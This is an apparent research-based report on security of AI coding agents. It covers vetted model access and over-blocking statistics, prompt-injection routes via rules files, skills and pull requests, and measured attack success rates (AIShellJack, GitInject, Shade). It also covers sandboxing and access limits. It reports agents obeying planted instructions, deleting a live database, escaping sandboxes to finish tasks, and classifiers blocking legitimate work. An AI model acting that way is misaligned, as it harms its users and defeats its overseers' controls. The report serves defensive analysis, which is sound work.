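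Gambit estimated that the agent made the gang 30–50% faster than working by hand. Reuters couldn't establish how much the agent contributed to the break-ins. That gain is believable for a gang that already knew how to attack companies, and it is a much more modest claim than Anthropic's.

### Who should get help with security work?

Since a model can't check a user's story, Anthropic has started checking some users itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

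Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that screen for risky tasks such as penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness). When the classifiers block a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The American government also restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The government lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 returned later for a smaller group of users.

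The case for vetting is that it provides information the conversation can't. The spies and the ransomware gang both got help by lying about their work, and an application at least gives someone a chance to check the lie. Vetting also matters more as models improve. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, Help Net Security reports. An attacker with the same ability could search for vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet.

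Defenders want that ability too. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may have no organisation to apply for access through, even if thousands of companies use it. Anthropic has widened access somewhat by letting Enterprise customers outside the vetting programme use Mythos 5.2 through its code-scanning product, but this does little to help such volunteers.

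Blocking also stops a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the new safeguards are just as robust. If both claims are right and users were asking for similar things, more than half of the old blocks were unnecessary. *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the first version, urges Anthropic to reduce false alarms because the vast majority of requests aren't malicious, though it finds it understandable that the company worries more about missing attacks.

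Vetting users also doesn't prevent misuse of models that are available without it. Gambit identified the model behind the Cursor agent as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was less capable than the models Anthropic restricts, so restricting Mythos wouldn't have stopped that gang. Attackers could also target vetted accounts. In the break-in that Trent described, the attacker took over a company's live session with a coding assistant, and a session with fewer safeguards would be more useful to an attacker.

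Some restrictions can apply to the task instead of the person. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's explanation of why that model lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which users usually receive software. Developers need to find bugs in source code, while attackers more commonly search compiled programs. The rule is imperfect because attackers can also read open-source code, and some people have good reasons to examine compiled programs. But it lets the volunteer check her library without applying for access. Identity checks are easier to justify for a narrower set of tasks, such as writing working exploits.

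### Testing the products people use

A better test would use finished products with their production safeguards on, and an outside organisation would run it. Each malicious project would be paired with a legitimate one of the same size that used the same techniques, so an agent could score well only by reading the evidence of each project's purpose somewhere in its files. Testers would give Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot the same tasks, and record whether an account that kept making malicious requests was eventually blocked.

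They would also need to measure how much the assistant helps an attacker. People of different skill levels could attempt the same simulated attack in a closed environment, some with the assistant and others with ordinary search engines and freely available models. If the assistant made little difference, there would be less reason to accept hundreds of wrongful refusals.

Researchers could use the Cursor logs to check whether models behave differently in tests. They could give current models the hackers' side of the 28 conversations and see where the models refuse. A real attacker would change approach after a refusal, so this would only show how the models respond to requests that had worked before.

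Evaluating the vetting would require Anthropic to publish how many organisations apply, how many it rejects, how long they wait and how many approved accounts it later bans. Investigators who find an attacker's server could also report which models the attacker used. If most attackers used models that anyone can download, vetting would mainly delay defenders.

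## Can assistants resist instructions planted in a project?

An attacker who can't get past a model's refusals, or doesn't want to risk having an account banned, can try to use a developer's agent instead by planting an instruction in something it will read, such as a web page about time zones. The agent has to use the information on the page without obeying any instructions in it.

### One stream of text

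The model receives its whole prompt, including the developer's request, the rules file, error messages and web pages, as a single sequence of tokens. The harness adds labels to show where each part begins and what priority it has, but the labels are tokens too, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Training makes the model tend to follow these priorities, but a well-written instruction on a web page can sometimes overcome that tendency.

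David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares planted instructions with an older problem in databases. Websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor who typed part of a command could get the database to run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never reads the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from other text.

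An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file. The installation guide for a software library is mostly instructions, and a developer who asks an agent to set up the library wants it to follow them. The agent has to judge whether each instruction serves the developer's request, and an attacker can write a harmful instruction that appears to serve it.

### Where planted text gets in

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, and Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, describe many routes into a real project:

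- rules files, and "skills", which are sets of instructions that developers download to teach an agent a particular job;
- documentation, comments in the code and even the names of files;
- bug reports and pull requests, which anyone can submit to most public projects;
- the outside libraries that a project depends on, which come with their own files;
- web pages that the agent opens;
- descriptions of connected tools, which an outside service supplies to tell the agent what each tool does;
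- live messages, such as those in a Slack channel that the agent is summarising.

Some of these routes relied on ordinary software faults that a company could fix. In Claude Code, a poisoned configuration file could run code before the developer saw the prompt to trust the project, according to Liu and colleagues. Maloyan and Namiot describe a fault in Copilot that let planted text get the agent to change its own settings and turn on auto-approval. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 by requiring the user to make that change. Each such fix closes one route but leaves the model just as susceptible to planted instructions.

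Skills are a particular worry because developers install them for an agent to obey. Snyk, a security company, scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public collections and found critical security problems in 13.4%. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill without review. Snyk sells products that look for such problems, and a security problem isn't always a deliberate attack. But of the skills it confirmed as malicious, 91% combined planted instructions with conventional malware.

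Multi-file tasks increase the danger because the agent reads more text from outside the team and needs more freedom to act. To correct one function, an agent may need to read only a few files that the team wrote itself. To add time zones across a whole application, it might also read a date library's documentation, several old bug reports and a web page about daylight saving, all written by outsiders. It also has to run a migration, install packages and start the tests, so an attacker whose instruction gets through has more powers to misuse.

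### What AIShellJack measured

The most detailed published test of coding products comes from the same research group. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes AIShellJack, a system with 314 planted instructions. These cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' methods, including stealing passwords, creating user accounts and switching off security software.

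The researchers added each instruction to a rules file from a popular public collection. They then opened a matching open-source project in Cursor or Copilot and asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules. Auto-approval was on, and the agent had three minutes.

The researchers tested Cursor in Auto mode, which chooses the model itself, against all 314 planted instructions in each of five projects. The attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%, depending on the project. They also tested named models on one of the five, a TypeScript project. Copilot resisted more attacks there than Cursor did. Attacks on Copilot succeeded 52.2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

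They recorded separately how often the agent ran any terminal command at all. An agent reorganising code has good reasons to run commands, so this number shows little about whether the attacker got anywhere. Two of the results from the TypeScript project show the difference:

| What the agent did | Cursor, Auto mode | Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ran no commands | 12.1% | 11.5% |
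| Ran only ordinary development commands | 4.5% | 44.9% |
| Began the planted task without completing it | None recorded | 2.5% |
| Ran the planted command (attack succeeded) | 83.4% | 41.1% |

Both products ran commands in about 88% of tests, but the attacker succeeded twice as often against Cursor.

AIShellJack counted an attack as successful when enough of the agent's command matched the one the researchers expected, so an attack could count without achieving everything the attacker wanted. The researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. If that share also holds for the project with the 84.1% success rate, about 75% of the attacks there worked completely.

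The overall rates also combine attacks that differ greatly in harm. In Cursor's Auto mode, 91.1% of attempts to gather information about the machine succeeded, and some of those only listed its settings. The rate was 68.2% for stealing login details and 55.6% for sending data out, though the last figure comes from only nine instructions, tried once in each project. Those last two rates are still alarming for the attacks that matter most, but they are well below 84%.

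In a smaller experiment with 20 of the attacks, the attacker's wording mattered far more than the developer's request. Between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded with each version of the request, even when it didn't mention the rules file. When the attacker's wording changed, two versions succeeded 17 and 19 times, while two others succeeded once and not at all. The agents did ignore some planted instructions, but an attacker could test several versions and use one that works.

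Permission prompts wouldn't necessarily have stopped these attacks. In another test on one project, the researchers planted an instruction to put the harmful command inside the program the agent was editing, and the agent did so in 277 of 314 cases. The command would then run when the developer started her own program, which she does many times a day and has no reason to question.

These results are for products from mid-2025, Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot in VS Code 1.102, and both companies have since replaced their models and changed how approval works. The five projects were also small, at 1,400 to 10,000 lines of code, whereas Bun had more than half a million. An agent loads a rules file however large the project is, so size may not matter much when the bad instructions are in that file. But the study doesn't show how often an agent working through a big repository would obey an instruction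 buried in an ordinary source file. The researchers also ran each test only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

### When nobody is watching the agent

In AIShellJack's tests, a developer had at least chosen to open the project. Many teams also run agents in their build pipelines, the automated jobs that check each proposed change. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 pipeline files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's agent for this purpose in September 2026. Some of those pipelines wait for a person's approval before they process a stranger's contribution, but the researchers studied the ones that don't.

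Researchers created temporary repositories on GitHub, ran real pipelines in them and tried 11 attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity.

The most effective method was to include a rules file in a pull request. The pipeline fetches the proposed version of the project for review, and the agent loads the new rules file as if the project's owners had written it. A stranger can therefore give instructions to the agent reviewing their contribution before anyone has approved it.

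Both rules-file attacks worked on seven of the nine models tested. Most models were much harder to fool through the text of a pull request or bug report. Six of the nine resisted every instruction placed there, excluding an attack that only ran up the owner's bill. The researchers also gave the seven vulnerable models the same instruction by both routes, and in ten of 14 comparisons it worked only when it was in a rules file. The models had learned not to follow instructions in a pull request's description, but the harness gave the same words higher priority when they came from a rules file.

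Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both rules-file attacks, so a model can sometimes detect a bad instruction that appears to come from the project's owner. It can't do so reliably without also treating the owner's real rules as suspect. In Xu and Wu's study, coding agents followed an outdated rules file about 90% of the time, even when all the existing code contradicted it. This tendency to follow rules files also makes planted ones effective.

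One of the rules-file attacks stole an access key. In the other, which needed no commands, a pull request contained a security weakness and a rules file that narrowed what the reviewing agent was supposed to look for. Claude missed the weakness, although it had reported it when the rules file wasn't there. A team that relies on automated review could merge such a change without any sign of a problem.

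The researchers could block some of these attacks by deciding in advance whose files count as instructions. Removing text files of this type from the pull request before the agent started stopped six of nine attacks, but the agent then failed one of five legitimate reviews. Refusing to run the agent on outsiders' contributions stopped all nine, but it leaves the project without automated review for the contributors it knows least.

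Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack only five times. An attack that works as often as 43% of the time could still fail five times in a row, so the models' clean results are weaker evidence of resistance than they seem. The researchers also changed one setting in Google's pipeline so that strangers' pull requests could reach its secret keys. Some project owners choose that setting, but it made the tested pipeline riskier than the standard one. The researchers reported the weaknesses to all the providers, who may have fixed some of them since.

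The study also casts doubt on tests that only simulate an agent's tools. The researchers ran three well-known simulations on 69 possible attacks, of which 14 worked in the real pipelines. The best simulation predicted four of the 14, and the other two predicted none. These simulations weren't designed for build pipelines, and they left out details such as where a pipeline stores its keys. A low attack success rate in a simulation may therefore mean only that the simulation left out something the attacker would have used.

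### Attacks outside the laboratory

Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers attacking their own test machines. In one confirmed case, on 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line agent on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. Isbarov and colleagues cite the company's post-mortem as a case in which planted instructions on GitHub led to tampered files in a build system, and then to stolen credentials.

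Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because the attacker reaches many victims through one supplier. The attacker had to fool an agent with the planted text in only one project to endanger everyone who installed that project's product.

The malicious skills that Snyk found are also real, and they show that attackers are trying this method, but not how many developers they have harmed. The faults in Claude Code and Copilot are a different kind of evidence, because a fault can be serious even if no attacker has used it. The break-in that Mandiant reported did cause damage, but the attacker controlled a live session and did not need to plant instructions.

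One well-documented case doesn't show how common these attacks are. Some victims will never learn why a password leaked, and a company that does find out may not publish the details. Attackers can also still use older methods, such as tricking people into giving up their passwords, and may not bother with agents until those methods become harder.

### How small risks add up

Newer models resist planted instructions much better than those in the AIShellJack study. For its July 2026 system card on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used an automated attacker called Shade, from the security company Gray Swan, on 40 coding scenarios. Shade made 200 attempts at each one. Anthropic ran the test with and without "probes", an extra safeguard that inspects the results of the agent's tools before the model acts on them. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning turned on:

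| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Opus 5 stopped more than 99% of attempts, but the attacker still broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once, because small chances add up over many attempts. If the attempts had been independent, a 0.56% success rate over 200 attempts per scenario would be expected to break about 67% of the scenarios (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰), or 27 of the 40, which is about twice as many as the attacker broke.

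The difference arises because attempts on the same scenario aren't independent. Some scenarios have a weakness that the attacker can find repeatedly, while others resist every attempt. The pattern is the same for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks on it succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, about 38% would have succeeded with ten and more than 99% with 100.

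Most of what an agent reads isn't hostile. If a share *h* of outside texts contains a planted instruction, and each planted instruction succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that any one text takes over the agent is *h* × *p*. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent reads 100 outside texts every working day, that one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and that 1% of those instructions succeed. Over a year of 250 working days, the developer using the agent has about a 2.5% chance of at least one successful attack. A company with 1,000 such developers would expect about 25 successful attacks a year.

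The number could vary widely from year to year around that average. If the company's developers all use the same model and the same date library, one planted line in the library's documentation might take over hundreds of agents on the same morning, or none of them. Attackers also choose where to put their text. A hostile instruction in a popular library will reach far more agents than one on a rarely visited page, so the share of text on the internet that is hostile is a poor guide to how much of what agents read is hostile.

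Anthropic's test was unrealistically hard in some ways. Real attackers don't usually know exactly what task an agent is doing, and someone may notice after 50 failed attempts. But it was easier in another way, because Shade had practised on earlier models rather than the newer ones it was used against. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 might have done better. Anthropic usually also pays outside testers to attack its latest model directly, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published these results.

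### Can training solve it?

Attack success rates have fallen quickly, which is reason for optimism. Without the extra safeguard, Shade's success rate fell by a factor of more than 12 between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Results also differ a great deal between companies' models, which suggests that developers' choices matter. On a Gray Swan test that isn't limited to coding, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison.

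The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on another result in the same system card. Professional testers attacked Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios, ten times each, and never succeeded. With only 129 scenarios tested, up to about 2% of such scenarios could still be breakable. The result also doesn't show that training solved the problem, because Anthropic had turned on auto mode, an extra safeguard. Without any extra safeguards, the testers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios.

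An assistant that resists planted instructions in one setting may not resist them in another. Without extra safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in Anthropic's coding test but 29.7% in its browsing test. The tests used different attackers and scenarios, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. VentureBeat reports a similar contrast for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, but when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. A coding agent that opens a browser to test the time-zone form switches settings within a single task.

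Maloyan and Namiot's January 2026 review is the most pessimistic published assessment. They conclude that most of 18 published defences stopped fewer than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies how a defence responds and changes the attack to get round it. Makers or earlier studies had reported that less than 12% of attacks got past six programs that detect planted instructions, but adaptive attackers got past them 78–93% of the time.

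The review is less solid than those numbers make it seem. Maloyan and Namiot ran no tests of their own and took the adaptive results from earlier research. Their summary refers to 18 defences, but elsewhere they say they analysed 12. They also describe attacks that sent data out as AIShellJack's most successful, though these were the least successful category in Cursor's Auto mode. Most importantly, the six detection programs are separate products that companies add to a model, so their failure is weak evidence about how well a model can learn to resist by itself.

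The review and Anthropic's results don't necessarily conflict, because the adaptive attackers had studied the defences they faced, while Shade had practised on older models. Neither source shows how Opus 5 would perform against an attacker with time to study it.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at three universities used two automated tools to attack Qwen3-4B, a small model. One tool found 7,132 successful attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a separate version of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on both. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection obeyed the attacker in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the version trained on the smaller one.

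A difference of eight tasks could be partly luck, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of four such comparisons. They think many of the attacks in the larger collection were the same trick in different words. They then built PIPETTE, a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new kinds of trick and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were easy to attack.

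The retrained model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, 64.95% compared with 61.86%. This matters because a defence can block attacks while also stopping the agent from doing useful work. In one test, a detection program called PromptGuard blocked a few more attacks than PIPETTE by discarding any document that looked suspicious. The agent then often lacked the information it needed and finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks.

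Newer agents can also give in to open demands from other agents. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that nine recent models ran an untrusted script in 24% of trials when other agents on a help forum demanded it in return for advice, but in no trials with an ordinary forum.

OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and David C at the National Cyber Security Centre holds the same view. Anthropic's falling rates are consistent with this, because a model can become very hard to trick without anyone being able to guarantee that it will resist the next attempt. A properly written database command does provide that guarantee, however many times an attacker tries.

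With its probes on, Opus 5 resisted about 998 of every 1,000 attempts by a persistent automated attacker. That is probably good enough for an agent working with invented customer records, but it is much riskier for one with the password to the live database.

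## Do limits on access contain the damage?

Training and screening make an agent less likely to obey a planted instruction or exceed its orders, and limits on access reduce the damage when it still does. An agent with no way into the live database can't delete it, whoever gave the instruction. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic advises companies to limit the "blast radius", the most damage an agent could do, before they try to steer the model's behaviour. The company also describes several failures of its own limits.

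### What each limit stops

A sandbox normally limits both the files a command can touch and the sites it can contact. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), neither limit works well alone. An agent that follows a planted instruction can send a developer's keys to an attacker if its network access is unrestricted. If only its file access is unrestricted, it can escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

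Claude Code and Cursor both restrict writing more than reading. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that sandboxed commands can change files only in the project folder, but by default can read nearly everything on the computer, including files that hold passwords for cloud services. Since October 2026, Cursor has let users require the agent to ask before reading outside the project. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that a sandboxed Claude Code couldn't steal a developer's keys even after a successful attack. With the default settings, the agent can read the keys, so only the network limit would prevent the theft.

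A network limit is usually a list of permitted sites, and data may leak through any of them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers. An outside report showed that a planted instruction could make it upload a user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. The company now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own credential, and it has concluded that permitting a site means permitting everything people can do there. By that standard, Cursor's default list permits a lot, since it includes GitHub and other sites where people can publish code as well as download it.

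A company can also limit what a credential (a password, key or access token) allows and how long it lasts. A token that expires in an hour is useless to a thief who tries it the next day, but the time limit does little to prevent damage by the agent itself. It would not have stopped Cursor's agent, which deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, but a token that could only manage web domains would have. It is safer still if the agent never holds the credential. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a program outside the sandbox keeps the key to the user's repository and adds it to a request only after checking, for example, that the agent is pushing to the right branch.

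Nobody can change a protected branch without meeting the project's conditions, such as passing tests and getting a colleague's approval. This keeps an agent's mistakes out of the main copy until someone has had a chance to find them. However, the colleague may approve a change without reading it, and branch protection does not protect anything outside the repository.

Many companies also separate production, the live system that customers use, from the machines where developers and agents work. Replit did this with its databases after the Lemkin incident. If an agent wrecks the development database, the developer can rebuild it. But the code still goes live eventually, along with any faults nobody has found.

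Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too and someone has tested that they restore properly. If the booking company copies its database at 2 a.m. every day and an agent deletes the original at 5 p.m., even a perfect restoration loses 15 hours of bookings. Backups also can't make the customer list secret again if someone has copied it.

A disposable cloud machine keeps the agent away from the developer's own files. According to Cursor's *Security overview*, Cursor gives every cloud agent a separate virtual machine but keeps encrypted copies of the disk, including the code, until 90 days have passed without use. A sandbox on the developer's computer may be less separate. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the agent works directly on the developer's project folder by default, so deleting a file there deletes the developer's copy.

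| Limit | Mistaken instruction | Harmful request | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and network sandbox | Keeps stray changes inside the project | Little, if the user can switch it off | Blocks theft, except through permitted sites |
| Narrow or short-lived credential | Prevents actions the task doesn't need | Stops users who have no wider credential | Reduces what an attacker can do, and for how long |
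| Protected branch | Gives a reviewer a chance to object | Stops one person merging alone | Gives a reviewer a chance to spot sabotage |
| Separate production access | Keeps unfinished work away from customers | Stops users without that access | Keeps live data out of reach |
| Tested backup | Restores lost data | Restores it, if the user can't delete the backup | Restores lost data, but not secrecy |
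| Disposable cloud machine | Confines damage to a copy | Protects the company's other machines | Protects the laptop, but not data copied to the cloud |

None of these limits would block a bad design request, such as storing time zones as hours from Greenwich. The agent needs no special access to carry it out, and only a reviewer who thinks of daylight saving would stop it.

The limits also do little against a malicious user who controls the settings. An attacker using their own machine can leave the sandbox off. The limits do protect an employer from a dishonest employee if someone other than the employee sets them.

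Limits on access are most valuable when a harmful instruction looks legitimate to the model. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Its routine steps included an instruction to send login details to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. These all used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often other prompts would work. The model's safeguards check for actions the user didn't request, but here the user appeared to have requested the theft. Blocking access to the login files or the outside address would still have prevented it.

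### What the products restrict by default

The main products start with different limits:

| | Copilot cloud agent | Cursor on the developer's machine | Claude Code on the developer's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it can make changes | One branch of one repository | Mainly the project folder, for sandboxed commands | The project folder, and elsewhere if the second model allows it |
| Internet access | A list of permitted sites | A list of permitted sites, for sandboxed commands | Whatever the second model allows |
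| How to remove the main limits | Turn off the firewall | Choose Run Everything | Choose Bypass permissions |

The entries for Claude Code assume auto mode without the sandbox. As of July 2026, Anthropic left the sandbox off until a user or employer enabled it. If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code ran commands without it unless configured otherwise. The sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, and it limits terminal commands but not Claude Code's other built-in tools.

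Cursor sandboxes terminal commands whenever it can and sends the rest to a second model for review. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can request to run it outside, and the second model reviews that request too. Claude Code has a similar exception, which employers can disable. Cursor's Run Everything mode removes the sandbox, the second model's review and the restrictions on reading. Claude Code's Bypass permissions mode still shows a prompt before it deletes the user's home folder, but users can turn that prompt off.

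Copilot's cloud agent can't approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who requested the work can't give any approval the project requires. GitHub also withholds from the agent any comments by people who can't write to the repository, which closes one route for planted instructions. GitHub says the agent's firewall doesn't cover connected tools or the steps that prepare the machine, and warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. A repository's administrators can turn the firewall off unless their organisation prevents them, which GitHub has let organisations do since April 2026 (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*).

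Cloud agents from other companies differ in how much internet access they have by default. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex has none by default after it sets up the machine. Cursor's cloud agents have open access unless someone restricts it. Cursor argues that an isolated agent with restricted internet access can be safer than a developer's laptop, which is reasonable, but its own agents don't have restricted internet access by default.

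### Agents in automated pipelines

Nobody is present in a build pipeline to answer a permission prompt, so recent versions of Claude Code start such runs in manual mode and refuse any action that would need approval. The pipeline's owner has to permit actions in advance or switch to auto mode. Claude Code also ignores an auto mode setting in a project's own settings file, so a downloaded repository can't turn on auto mode.

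Cursor's cloud agents never pause for approval. The safeguards are the isolated machine, any network limits, and a person's review of the draft pull request.

When Copilot's cloud agent starts work automatically, by default it ignores bug reports and other events from people who can't write to the repository. The person who sets up the automation chooses which tools the agent can use but can't approve the resulting pull request. GitHub also waits for someone to approve the project's other automated jobs before running them on Copilot's code, although an administrator can remove that step. This approval matters because those jobs may have access to secret keys that the agent doesn't.

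Ignoring outsiders is the safest of these defaults, and it stopped every pipeline attack that Isbarov and colleagues tested it against. An open-source project that still wants automated reviews of outsiders' work could run the agent on a machine with no secret keys and no permission to change anything, and have the agent leave comments for a person to read.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison's test identifies agents that could leak data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to agents that could be tricked into breaking something. Until researchers can reliably detect planted instructions, Meta proposes that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these abilities in one session:

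- **A:** reading material that an outsider could have written;
- **B:** reaching private data or sensitive systems;
- **C:** changing things or communicating with the outside world.

If the task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the company must have another reliable way of checking them.

The time-zone task could easily use all three. The agent reads a web page about daylight saving (A), works in private code beside a copy of the customer records (B), and then edits files and pushes a branch (C). It needs C because the developer wants it to write code. Replacing the customer records with invented ones reduces B considerably, and would be enough if the project were open source. But the booking company's code is private, and a planted instruction could still make the agent send it to a competitor.

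That leaves A. The developer could ask one agent, with web access but no repository, how programs should store time zones. It recommends place names such as "Europe/Madrid". She reads the answer and includes it in her request to a second agent, in a new session, which has the repository but can't open web pages or strangers' bug reports.

She has to read the first agent's report before it goes to the second, because it can contain a planted instruction. Anthropic warns against trusting a report more because it comes from one of the company's own agents.

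The project's outside libraries are harder to remove because the agent may need to read them. Meta's example of an internal coding agent also avoids untrusted input, by filtering what the agent reads according to who wrote it. A small company probably has no such filter, but it could block all outgoing traffic during the second session, so that an instruction planted in a library could damage only a disposable copy of the project. A person could then check the change before it goes any further.

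Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. Meta's internal coding agent can change live systems with little human involvement, so the agent could satisfy the rule and still delete a database. PocketOS's agent deleted a database without being attacked.

### What sandboxing saves and costs

Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use, according to its 2025 announcement. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, from Cursor (Haugland et al., 2026), reports that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

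One of these numbers counts prompts and the other counts stops, in different products with different rules about when to ask, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is twice as good. Each comes from the product's own vendor, and neither measures how much damage the sandbox prevented. Fewer prompts might help people read the ones that remain, but neither company reports testing this.

The drawbacks of access limits are less well measured. Haugland writes that even ordinary builds and tests can need unexpected permissions, so a simple sandbox would interrupt the agent's work. Early on, Cursor's agents kept retrying blocked commands. They recovered much better, and scored higher on Cursor's internal benchmark, once the harness showed them which limit had blocked the command.

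Some developers turned the sandbox off. In *Agents not able to connect to the internet anymore*, a post on Cursor's forum, one says an update moved him into a sandbox where his database tests stopped working because the agent couldn't connect to the database on his own machine. He switched back to running without a sandbox, although permission to reach that one database might have been enough. In February 2026, about a third of requests on the platforms that Cursor's sandbox supported used it.

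Stronger isolation creates other problems. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so it couldn't start when the machine failed to start. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing inside the machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records afterwards, but admits this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Access one task at a time

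Some developers reasonably object to these limits. Agents are useful for multi-file work because they can search widely, run programs and respond to the results, and each restriction takes away some of that ability. The essay *Agentics* argues that people want agents to be autonomous, easy to set up and secure, but "in practice, we can only pick two". It says that building a proper isolated service can take a month, which is a long time for a team that only wants to add one column.

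Much of the access that agents have, however, is access that the current task doesn't need. For the time-zone change, the agent needs:

- the project folder, to write the code;
- one package site, to install a date library;
- a practice database with invented customers, to run the tests;
- permission to push to one branch, to propose the change.

The agent never needs access to the live database. Once a colleague has approved the migration, the company's release system can run it with a credential the agent doesn't have. Cowork has finer controls for files, including a setting that lets the agent edit but not delete them. If a fault appears only with real customer data, the company could give the agent read-only access for a day to a copy of that data without names or addresses.

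Granting access by task is difficult because developers don't always know in advance what a task will require, and every exception is another request for someone to approve without much thought. A narrow grant also does little if the agent can find credentials with broader access, like the token that PocketOS's agent found. Anthropic has also seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved.

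OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone authorised. PocketOS's agent had a valid credential, but nobody had authorised what it did with it. Checking only the token can't detect this, so the company also needs to limit what each token can do and require a person to confirm any irreversible action.

The objection is therefore strongest for small teams and occasional tasks, where the setup can take more work than the agent saves. A ready-made cloud agent needs much less setup. A month of preparation is easier to justify for a company that runs agents every day.

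### Who is responsible for a misleading prompt?

Approval is a meaningful limit only if people can tell what they are approving. In 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found approval dialogs in several coding products that misstated what users were approving. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, there was no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

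Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the issue high-severity or critical and released fixes. Anthropic rejected the report, saying the user had trusted the folder at the start of the session and then approved the edit. But it added a warning around the time Wiz published, and has since changed how Claude Code handles the situation.

Anthropic's position has some logic. A developer who trusts a stranger's project takes a risk even without an agent, because the project's ordinary setup program could be just as dangerous. A vendor can't promise that everything in a trusted folder is safe. Anthropic had also accepted responsibility for what happens before the user trusts a folder, by fixing three faults that let a project run code before that point.

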